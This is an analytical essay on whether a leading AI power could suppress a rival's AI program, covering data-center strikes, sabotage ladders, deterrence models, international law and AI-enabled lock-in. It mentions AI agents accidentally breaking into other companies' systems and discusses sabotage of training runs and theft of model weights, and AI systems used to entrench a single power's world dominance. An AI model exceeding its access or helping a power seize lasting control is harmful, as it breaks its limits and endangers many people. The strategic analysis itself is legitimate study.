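The drones damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage, according to Amazon in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Amazon divides its Emirati data centers into three zones, all within 100 kilometers of each other, so that one can take over if another fails. Two of the three went down at the same time, and the third kept running but strained under the extra traffic. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports disruptions to banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery.

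The disruption lasted much longer than early reports suggested when they called it local and limited. Iran hit the sites several more times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that in September Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain region had been effectively offline since the damage spread to several zones there. The Emirates are now considering underground data centers.

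The attack was also cheap. Analysts commonly put the price of Iran's long-range drones at tens of thousands of dollars each, while the chips alone in a site with 10,000 H100s cost several hundred million dollars. Amazon's sites had guards, fences and cameras, but these can't stop a drone.

We can learn little from the Gulf strikes about how a state would respond to an attack made in peacetime. According to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*, they came a day after American and Israeli strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, and Iran was firing at several Gulf states at once. The United States was already bombing Iran, so it didn't have to decide whether to go to war over a data center. The Gulf strikes also did little to slow Amazon, which told customers to move to other regions and has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026.

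### How many sites would a leader have to destroy?

China is a much harder target than the Gulf. Its government has encouraged companies to build data centers inland, in places such as Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. Zhongwei, a data center hub in Ningxia, is about a thousand kilometers from the sea. An attacker would need stealth bombers or long-range missiles that could get through Chinese air defenses.

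Outsiders don't have a full count of China's AI data centers, so they can only roughly estimate the number of targets. Suppose China has 2 million H100-equivalents. If each site holds 100,000, the attacker has to destroy 20 sites, most of them with several buildings. If each holds 10,000, the number rises to 200. Even if the attacker found and destroyed 90 percent of those 200, China would keep 20 sites, any one of which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten months.

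Chip factories are a more tempting target than data centers because there are fewer of them. SMIC makes its most advanced chips at a handful of plants, mainly in Shanghai, and it couldn't replace wrecked ASML machines with new ones if export controls held. China's existing chips would keep working, but the country would struggle to add more for years. But Shanghai has about 25 million people, and Chinese fabs also supply makers of phones, cars and appliances. Beijing would see such an attack as an attack on the whole economy.

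A rival that expects air strikes can also build its data centers underground. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) estimates that burying a data center makes construction take three to five times as long, adding several years, and raises the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. That is as much as Beijing's entire draft plan for a national network of data centers. Adding chips later would be close to impossible, and saboteurs would have years to interfere with construction.

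But this estimate is for one of the world's largest supercomputers, and a rival that only wants to avoid exclusion can bury a much smaller site. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then after six years of digging the rival needs about one seven-hundredth of the compute it would have needed at the start. The leader has bombs that reach underground, as it showed in Iran, but they are heavy, few aircraft can carry them, and pilots must know where to drop them.

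### When does a preventive attack pay?

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. Part of his answer is that a declining state may not be able to trust any deal, because nothing can force its rising rival to keep a promise not to exploit its later strength. If a large, rapid shift in power is coming, the declining state may do better by fighting while it still has the advantage.

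Suppose everything the two states are competing over is worth 1. If the leader fights now, it can expect 0.70 minus its losses from the war. If it waits, the rival catches up and the leader gets 0.50. The leader therefore attacks if its losses would be 0.15, which leaves it with 0.55, but waits if they would be 0.25, which leaves it with only 0.45.

If each state loses 0.15 by fighting, the war leaves the leader with 0.55 and the rival with 0.15. Both would do better with a lasting split of 0.60 for the leader and 0.40 for the rival, but the rival can't credibly promise to keep to it, because once it has caught up it can demand 0.50.

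Nuclear weapons add a small chance of an enormous loss. Suppose the leader would ordinarily lose 0.05 by striking data centers, where 1 is the value of everything it is competing for, and a nuclear exchange would add a loss of 5. The table shows the highest chance of a nuclear exchange the leader could accept and still break even.

| Leader's share if it waits | Highest total cost at which attacking pays | Highest acceptable chance of a nuclear exchange |
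|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 3% |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 7% |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 11% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the leader's willingness to take a nuclear risk depends on what it fears. A leader that expects to share the lead with China has very little reason to take such a risk, but it might accept a much larger one if it expects China to build superintelligence and dominate it.

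Powell's model assumes that war settles the contest permanently, which overstates what a leader would gain by attacking data centers. Suppose a raid delays the rival by four years in a contest that lasts twenty. The leader then gets its extra 0.20 for only a fifth of the time, an average gain of 0.04. That is less than the ordinary cost of 0.05, so the raid would leave the leader worse off even without any risk of nuclear war. The raid could be worthwhile if the leader can use those four years to get so far ahead that the rival never catches up.

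In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added that the rival chooses whether to build up its strength. If the leader can see the buildup and would gain by attacking, the rival expects an attack and doesn't start, so the threat alone suppresses the program. If an attack would leave the leader worse off, the rival can build up safely, and there is still no war. War becomes likely when the leader would gain by attacking but can't see clearly what the rival is doing. The rival may then build up in secret, hoping to avoid detection, and the leader may attack a program that doesn't exist. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

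The leader probably can't attack a nuclear-armed China without suffering unacceptable harm, so China can build up its AI expecting not to be bombed. The Soviet Union and China both developed nuclear weapons this way, without being attacked. If the leader's fear grew until an attack seemed worthwhile, the two sides would be in the most dangerous situation in Debs and Monteiro's model, because outsiders can see data centers but not algorithms.

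### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Either side in an AI race could expect to grow weaker relative to the other. A leader may fear that its rival will catch up, and a rival may fear that the leader will soon gain a permanent lead. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is mainly about the rival's fear.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would let another build superintelligence, because the leader could either use the system to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Since both outcomes threaten other states' survival, those states will disable the project before it reaches superintelligence, and a leader that understands this will not try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this situation to nuclear deterrence and think it already exists because data centers are so vulnerable.

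*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states agree on an escalation ladder, a shared ranking of actions by severity, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on their devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, secretly degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
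| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centers or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers at once, threats against assets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. In case they are wrong, they want states to build large data centers far from cities, open them to inspection and agree not to fortify them. They neither expect nor intend the standoff to last for decades.

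Permanently suppressing China, by contrast, would require the leader to destroy dozens or hundreds of sites, which is at the top of this escalation ladder. The leader would also have to be ready to do so again for as long as China kept trying.

### What if the leader is the attacker?

China has far more reason to resist suppression than the United States would have in the MAIM scenario that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. In that scenario, the United States would give up its attempt at dominance but remain a great power and probably stay ahead, whereas suppression would require China to accept inferiority for as long as the United States wanted.

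The leader also has more to lose. Suppose it has 11 million H100-equivalents and the rival has 1 million. If an exchange of attacks destroys half of each side's chips, the leader still has eleven times as many as the rival, but it has lost 5.5 million while the rival has lost half a million. The leader gains only if it can destroy a much larger share of the rival's chips than it loses of its own.

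The United States might be able to attack Chinese data centers without a wider war, because China would find it hard to bomb data centers in the United States with conventional weapons. As far as the public knows, China's intercontinental missiles carry nuclear warheads, and American officers couldn't tell whether an incoming missile carried a conventional one instead. China would do better to retaliate with hackers and saboteurs, or against American data centers in Asia and the Gulf. Its best target is TSMC, whose fabs in Taiwan make most of the United States' AI chips and are within easy reach of missiles on the mainland. If the United States bombed data centers in Inner Mongolia, it could therefore lose most of its supply of AI chips within a day.

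Some recent cases suggest that a limited attack on a nuclear-armed state can stay limited. In May 2025 India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan, and the fighting stopped after four days. A few weeks later Ukraine used smuggled drones to destroy Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, so under that policy it wouldn't answer a conventional raid with nuclear weapons.

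One raid on one data center might well end the same way. But India had limited aims, and both governments could claim success and stop. A campaign to permanently suppress Chinese AI would have no such stopping point unless China surrendered. The risk is greater because some of China's largest data center hubs are in Inner Mongolia, where researchers found in 2021 that China was building silos for nuclear missiles near Ordos. Chinese commanders who saw bombers heading there would have minutes to decide whether the target was the data centers or the silos.

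An attack on one rival could also alarm other states. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country like Russia, with nuclear weapons but a weak AI program, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leader or stealing its models. If the leader had just bombed China's program, Russia would have good reason to think it was next.

If China led in AI, suppressing the American program would be at least as hard for it as suppressing China's would be for the United States. An attack would have to cross the Pacific to reach American data centers, which outnumber China's, and China would face a nuclear arsenal several times the size of its own. The United States could also retaliate against Chinese factories and cities from bases in Japan and Guam.

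### Delaney's three premises

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and gives each a probability. He assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging, but notes the roles could be swapped.

His first premise, which he gives a 70 percent probability, is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. China has good spies and American labs are poorly protected, so Beijing should notice in advance, especially if development takes months or years. President Trump's remark in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins" (he calls AI "super intelligence", or SI), quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), also supports this premise. But influential people in China doubt that today's language models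 lead to superintelligence, and they may expect China's nuclear weapons to protect it whatever happens.

The next premise, which Delaney gives a 60 percent chance, is that China will act on this fear and delay American AI by at least six months. The possible actions range from cyberattacks, to hiring criminals to cut cables, to assassinating researchers, to missile strikes, to a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the country. He thinks China would find it hard to trust any American promise of restraint, since nobody could enforce it afterward. But China may hold back because it fears retaliation or believes it can keep up by copying American models.

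The last premise, also given a 60 percent probability, is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and a settlement that left both countries secure would give the United States most of what it wants. China might even accept limits on its own AI in return. But American leaders may refuse to look weak, may think China is bluffing, or may move their research to protected sites.

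Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. The premises don't need to be independent, because each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true. Delaney describes the result as the chance that AI slows by at least six months, but his second premise already includes that delay. By his definitions, the chance of such a delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, and 25 percent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down.

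His third premise is much less likely to hold if the leader is the attacker. The United States can back down and keep nearly everything it values, and China could make that more attractive by slowing down as well. A leader trying to suppress its rival offers no such exchange. The motive in his first premise is also weaker, because a state that is ahead can usually protect itself by staying ahead. Even if the attacks worked, the leader would gain perhaps six months, and its rival would then know what to expect.

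### Would anyone believe the threat?

A threat is less risky than an attack, so a leader would rather frighten its rival into stopping. Critics of MAIM have mostly argued about whether such threats can work, and their arguments also apply to a leader's threats.

Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no clear red line, because a developer can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the line can be drawn where large numbers of AI systems start designing their successors without human help. They add that threats can work without precise limits. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

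That is a good answer for a state that wants to prevent one extreme act. A leader practicing suppression has to draw its line much lower, at a level of capability it reached itself a year or two earlier. It would then have to justify a missile strike on a rival for doing what every AI company does.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a more basic problem. A state that gives in to a threat of sabotage loses its AI program, which is also the most it could lose by defying the threat, so it may as well continue and see whether the attack comes. Hendrycks and Khoja, who quote this objection, answer that the threat is useful even if the rival defies it. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, it might avoid the most dangerous methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal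 its intentions.

The RAND objection seems right to me as far as permanent suppression is concerned.

That reply covers only slowing the rival and learning about its intentions, but suppression requires the rival to stop. To make stopping the better choice, the leader would have to threaten something China values more than its AI program, such as its ports or its government. The leader would then be making a threat at the highest level of escalation before any fighting had begun.

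The rival may also doubt that the leader would attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim of sabotage can threaten to retaliate. The American nuclear review of 2018 suggested that Washington might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might rather risk American superintelligence than a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM works by disabling the project, so it doesn't depend on punishing anyone or even on anyone knowing who did it. They also expect attitudes to change as governments grasp the danger, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

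Anonymity helps with a cyberattack but not with an air campaign, because China would know within minutes who was bombing it. A leader that threatens to bomb data centers has to convince China that it would accept the consequences, but weighing the nuclear risk suggests that the leader often wouldn't.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that one attack would be enough, since the victim can rebuild, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja don't really dispute this, and say MAIM only has to hold off dangerous projects for some years. But a leader that wants to suppress its rival permanently would have to keep the threat credible under every future president.

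Rehman and his colleagues also warned that a state might misjudge its rival's progress and attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja again blame this risk on the race itself. A leader that tries to suppress its rival makes such mistakes more likely by driving the rival to hide its program.

### The law on preventive force

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, and a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". China and the United States each have a veto on the Council, so neither could get authorization to bomb the other.

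Many lawyers think a state may also strike first if an attack is about to happen. The test they usually cite comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces burned in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, argued that the need for self-defense had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that might produce a dangerous model next year falls far short of that test. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and called it self-defense, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the raid.

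Threats have the same legal problem as attacks. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening to use force is illegal if using it would be. A leader therefore couldn't lawfully announce that it would bomb any Chinese data center above a certain size.

Rehman and his colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defense for aggression, and that trying to dominate the world through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war. Existing law doesn't treat building a computer as an armed attack, although governments might come to see it differently. But even if they did, a leader that disabled every rival program to stay permanently on top would itself be making a bid for dominance, so by the same reasoning its rivals would be entitled to sabotage its data centers.

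The laws of war would also limit what the leader could legally attack. An attacker may target only military objectives and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. A data center that trains models for the army could qualify as a military objective, but one that mostly serves banks and hospitals probably wouldn't. Many data centers do both kinds of work.

Nobody could force a nuclear power to obey any of this, and governments that attacked nuclear programs in the past mostly ignored foreign condemnation. But a leader attacking data centers would need its allies more than those governments did. The export controls that would keep China from replacing what it lost depend on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States has also promised since 1960 to consult Japan before launching combat operations from bases there, and the Japanese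 government would know that China's missiles could reach those bases within minutes.

### The channel for AI incidents

Washington and Beijing have begun to prepare for crises over AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue that would meet again by November. Neither government describes these steps as a response to threats against data centers. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI" instead of "AI".

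They left the details for the November summit in Shenzhen. Neither statement explained what counted as an incident or who would answer the phone. A fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that on November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for a direct line to report serious incidents but didn't say whether it was working yet.

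The summit on November 19 produced little more. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account promised greater cooperation on AI but included no major breakthrough. Trump said he and Xi both favored minimal safeguards but hadn't discussed definitions. An analyst in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thought AI safety talks had probably become less likely after the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, partly because Beijing no longer knew whom in Washington to talk to.

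Bessent said afterward that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. That would help if military AI systems on both sides were reacting to each other faster than officers could follow. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in none of the summit's written statements. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia did put in writing that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times.

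A working crisis channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a war that neither side wanted. If an American lab's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's systems, as OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing concluded that it was under attack. But China would have to answer, and in February 2023 its defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

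The channel would be much less useful to a leader that was secretly sabotaging its rival. Chinese officials could call to ask whether the United States had ruined a training run, and the Americans would have to admit it, lie or refuse to answer. After a few such calls, China would have little reason to believe the Americans when they truthfully said an incident was an accident.

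## Could a lead in superintelligence make suppression permanent?

Several writers think that a leader that alone had superintelligence could end the contest with its rivals for good.

### From a small lead to world control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described how this might happen in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined an actor as having a *decisive strategic advantage* when its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). Such an actor could then create what Bostrom called a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which could stop other countries' AI programs through policing.

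Such an advantage starts with AI that can do AI research. Suppose a leader is six months ahead when it automates its research and begins working ten times as fast. In the six months before the rival does the same, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. When the rival speeds up too, it is still six months behind, but each month now brings ten times as much progress, so its AI is much further behind in ability than before.

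Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness, makes the boldest claims about what a leader could do with this gap. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's 20 to 30 year lead in weapons technology was in the 1991 Gulf War, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

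He doesn't think nuclear weapons would protect the rival. In his view, better sensors would find its submarines and mobile missiles, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage its launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile it had left.

The leader would then have to keep its dominant position. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that a dominant institution could do so for millions of years using artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The institution could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else and have them watch anyone who might create a competing power. A leader that wanted to suppress its rivals forever would probably need AI systems like these, because human inspectors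 retire, take bribes and change their minds.

### Would rivals copy the leader's AI?

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks whether a leading country could come to dominate the world through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so if one is eight times the size of another and both grow at the same rate, it stays eight times the size. AI that could do every job might change this, because a country could turn its output directly into more workers. Forethought models this kind of growth as

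Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. Under this formula an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the largest economy also grows fastest. Suppose the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and grows at 6 percent a year, while the rest of the world has 40 percent and grows at 4 percent. The leader's share rises to 69 percent after ten years, 86 percent after fifteen and 93 percent after sixteen. The formula can't hold for much longer, since it gives the leader infinite output during the seventeenth year.

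A country with less than half of the world's output would lose this contest if all the others traded with each other. The United States has about a quarter, so it would have to either more than double its share or act together with its allies. Forethought considers that much growth plausible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output.

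Copying, which already helps Chinese labs stay close to American ones, is a bigger problem. Sometimes an announcement is enough to make copying possible. When OpenAI presented o1, its first model trained to reason at length, it published a chart showing that the model did better the longer it computed. According to Forethought, this alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American firms with superintelligent AI could make a lot of money by showing, say, German manufacturers how to build better robots. The robots, and the factories for making more of them, would then be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to ban its companies' most profitable sales and accept slower growth at home. Forethought tentatively concludes that the United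 States or China could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop copying. It thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian states. American firms could then keep selling to Germany, though China could try to copy from German factories as well as American ones.

Secrets might be easier to keep once AI does the research, because a data center full of AI researchers has no employees to bribe or hire away. But the leader would have to keep its secrets until then. Aschenbrenner was confident in what a lead could do but doubted that this would happen. He wrote in Situational Awareness that American labs were trivially easy for China to infiltrate. A rival that stole an automated researcher could start improving AI rapidly, and might overtake the leader by being less careful. Aschenbrenner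 also thought China might build bigger training clusters, because in the previous decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

Even without copying, a lead may not last. If AI research eventually runs out of improvements, the rival in the earlier example reaches the limit six months after the leader and the gap closes. Forethought expects gaps between economies to close in the same way when they reach the limits of technology, unless the leader has already taken something that nobody can copy. Its example is sunlight. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a state that claimed the rest could stay ahead even after its inventions had spread. That is a long way off, but much sooner than that, a leader would have to turn a temporary lead in software into lasting control of something physical, and a nuclear-armed rival could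 threaten to retaliate if it tried.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

A nuclear state's safety depends on its *second-strike capability*, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI is unlikely to take this ability away.

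One argument is that a stronger opponent can push a state only so far while that state can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't dictate to Russia on matters that Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war. China might well see its AI program as such a matter if it thought losing the program meant losing its independence. To suppress the program, the leading state would then have to disarm China or risk nuclear war.

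To disarm a rival, the leader could try to destroy all its nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down whatever the rival fired. To destroy all the weapons, it would have to find the rival's nuclear-armed submarines. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the ocean distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan for wakes. But the rival could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines close to home, where it can protect them.

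Trucks that carry missiles are an easier target for AI, which is good at spotting a known shape in millions of images. But the rival can respond with cheap measures that don't require AI as good as the leader's, such as decoy trucks, faster trucks and netting over roads.

Command networks may be most exposed to AI-assisted hacking. But the attackers couldn't test their malware on the real network, because the rival might take the test for the start of a war. Some command bunkers are also 700 meters underground. And retaliation may not depend on the network. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch a counterattack if its leaders were dead.

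Missile defense could stop weapons that survived the first strike, but it would have to be extremely reliable. If a rival has 600 warheads, the leader's strike destroys 99 percent of them, and each of the six survivors has a 20 percent chance of getting past the defenses, the chance that at least one gets through is 74 percent. To reduce that to 10 percent, the defenses would need a more than 98 percent chance of stopping each warhead. Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

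Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could completely disarm a nuclear rival. The rival can cut its command systems off from outside networks, and tiny drones sent to attack its launchers would probably miss some. He thinks dozens of warheads might survive. He also distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes the leader almost certain to win, from an overwhelming one, which lets it win with almost no losses. With only a decisive advantage, the United States could defeat China and still lose several cities.

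The best recent argument on the other side is Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), which argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. If another missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. AI that did the engineering could cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000. The leader could then afford radar satellites that spot submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would also allow much smaller warheads, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and a president might be more willing to order it. Pimpale thinks AI could make a disarming strike affordable by the mid-2030s.

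Pimpale's numbers don't quite support his conclusion. He expects AI to cut costs about tenfold, which would bring the $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile, but his example needs a hundredfold cut. Even a tenfold cut is ambitious. At two rocket companies whose accounts he examined, research and administration made up 49 to 69 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the savings would have to come from manufacturing and parts. His partial answer is that design and testing also account for most of the price of parts. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost more than $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

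He also assumes that only the leader's costs fall. If Chinese AI stays about seven months behind, China's missiles and decoys will get cheaper too, a little later. The argument therefore works only if the AI gap is already very large. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a lot of hype about AI and deterrence, especially among people who work in the AI industry. The technologists' one good reply is that nobody can list the inventions a superintelligence would come up with. Lalwani herself said that a very fast takeoff, meaning a sudden leap in AI's abilities, could change her assessment.

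### Factories, and what the rival does meanwhile

AI may improve in weeks, but satellites and interceptors still have to be built in factories. The United States plans to launch the first of a new set of radar satellites in 2028, and a fleet that could watch every ocean would take years longer. Forethought estimates that after AGI the world's stock of machines and factories could double about once a year, though the author later said the first doublings might be faster because AI could be well beyond human level by then.

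The time a rival has to prepare depends heavily on how quickly the leader's output doubles. Suppose the leader can initially put interceptors into orbit at a rate of 1,000 a year and wants 31,000. If its output doubles every year, this takes five years. A rival whose AI is six months behind would have four and a half of those years to prepare, using AI at least as good as the leader's was at the start. If output doubles every month, the leader finishes in the ninth month, and the rival has less than three months.

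The rival wouldn't need secret intelligence to notice thousands of launches. Pimpale says it could respond by building more missiles, silos and submarines, putting its forces on higher alert, sabotaging the leader's AI, or asking for a treaty limiting satellites and interceptors. More missiles would help at first, but if the leader could build interceptors more cheaply, the rival would eventually lose that race. Sabotage has to come before the leader has trained a sufficiently capable AI. As in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, this gives the rival a reason to attack before anyone knows whether the leader's plan would work.

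Some of these responses are dangerous even if the leader never attacks. A rival that fears losing its missiles may decide to launch them as soon as its radars show an attack, and radars sometimes give false alarms. Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, summarizes their warning that AI could spur arms races and force dangerously short response times even if it never undermines deterrence.

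The leading power could try to avoid the slow build-up. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems might shut down an enemy's military by hacking, or threaten its leaders and their families with small drones, before the leading power had built much. This would give the rival the least time to react, but the plan would be untested. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. If the system had missed a submarine, the president would find out only after acting on its claim.

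### How long could suppression last?

If the leader does get control, it then has to keep it, and small yearly risks add up. The table extends the earlier twenty-year calculation to fifty years, again treating years and rivals as independent.

| Yearly chance of success against each rival | One rival for 50 years | Five rivals for 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | Less than 0.001% |
| 99% | 61% | 8% |
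| 99.9% | 95% | 78% |

A leader with a 99 percent chance each year of suppressing any one rival's AI program would probably fail against at least one of five rivals within fifty years. To have a 90 percent chance of suppressing all five for that long, it would need a 99.96 percent chance of success against each rival each year.

The number of rivals may be smaller than five. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, writes that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters, China had 15 percent, and everyone else had 10 percent. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, Segal thinks countries such as India, Japan and South Korea may never catch up. But falling compute needs and hidden sites could make some of them contenders again decades later.

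Real risks aren't independent either. A financial crisis or a new government in the leading country could end its efforts against all five rivals in the same year. If failures always came together, a leader with a 99 percent chance of success each year would have a 61 percent chance overall, however many rivals it had. The figure for five rivals is probably somewhere between 8 and 61 percent, because some causes of failure would affect efforts against every rival, while others, such as a clever engineer in one country, would affect only one.

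The yearly risk would also change over time, rising as rivals built up their own chip industries and falling if the leader got better at watching them. No one knows what the risk is to begin with. Suppose the leader's system is equally likely to have a 99.9 percent or a 95 percent chance of working each year. Its chance of lasting fifty years against one rival is then 51 percent, the average of 95 percent at the higher rate and 8 percent at the lower. Averaging the two yearly rates first would give 27 percent, which is too low. A system that has already worked for twenty years is probably one of the more reliable ones.

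If the yearly risk of failure stays fixed at any level above zero, suppression will eventually fail. A leader with a 99.9 percent chance of suppressing a single rival each year is more likely than not to have failed after 700 years. Suppression can last forever only if the yearly risk keeps shrinking. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every decade, the chance that suppression never fails is about 82 percent.

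*AGI and Lock-in* gives reasons to think that AI could reduce the risk in this way. Past governments fell because foreigners invaded, rulers died, new technologies changed what people believed, or soldiers changed sides. AI systems don't age, and a regime could keep copies of them in many places, so no single disaster would destroy them all. It could reset them often to a tested version, let an untouched copy of the original judge difficult cases, and have several copies vote on important decisions. It wouldn't need all this at the start, because it could first make itself secure for a few decades and then use that time to become secure for centuries.

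The paper discusses what would be possible without estimating how likely it is. Holden Karnofsky, who also finds lock-in plausible, called his own case for it "pretty hand-wavy" on his blog Cold Takes. A more important limitation for suppression is that the paper assumes an institution whose military and economic dominance nobody can challenge. AI inspectors could watch every Chinese data center only if China let them in or had lost the ability to keep them out. Until then, AI analysts would make the leader better at reading satellite images and intercepted messages, but they couldn't see inside a building any better than people can.

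### What could end it from inside?

The United States would hold about twelve presidential elections in fifty years. If each had a 10 percent chance of producing a president who gave up on suppression, the policy would have a 28 percent chance of surviving them all. Democracies can be more persistent than this. The United States has kept up its embargo against Cuba since the early 1960s, under presidents of both parties. But the embargo costs most Americans almost nothing, and Cuba can't do much in return, whereas suppressing China would be expensive and frightening.

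An autocracy replaces its leader less often, but a new leader can bring bigger changes. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI might remove some other threats to an autocrat. A ruler with obedient robot police and soldiers, as Aschenbrenner imagines, doesn't have to worry about a coup. Medicine developed with AI might also keep the ruler alive much longer, but this may not add much to his time in power. One analysis cited in *AGI and Lock-in* found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if people didn't age.

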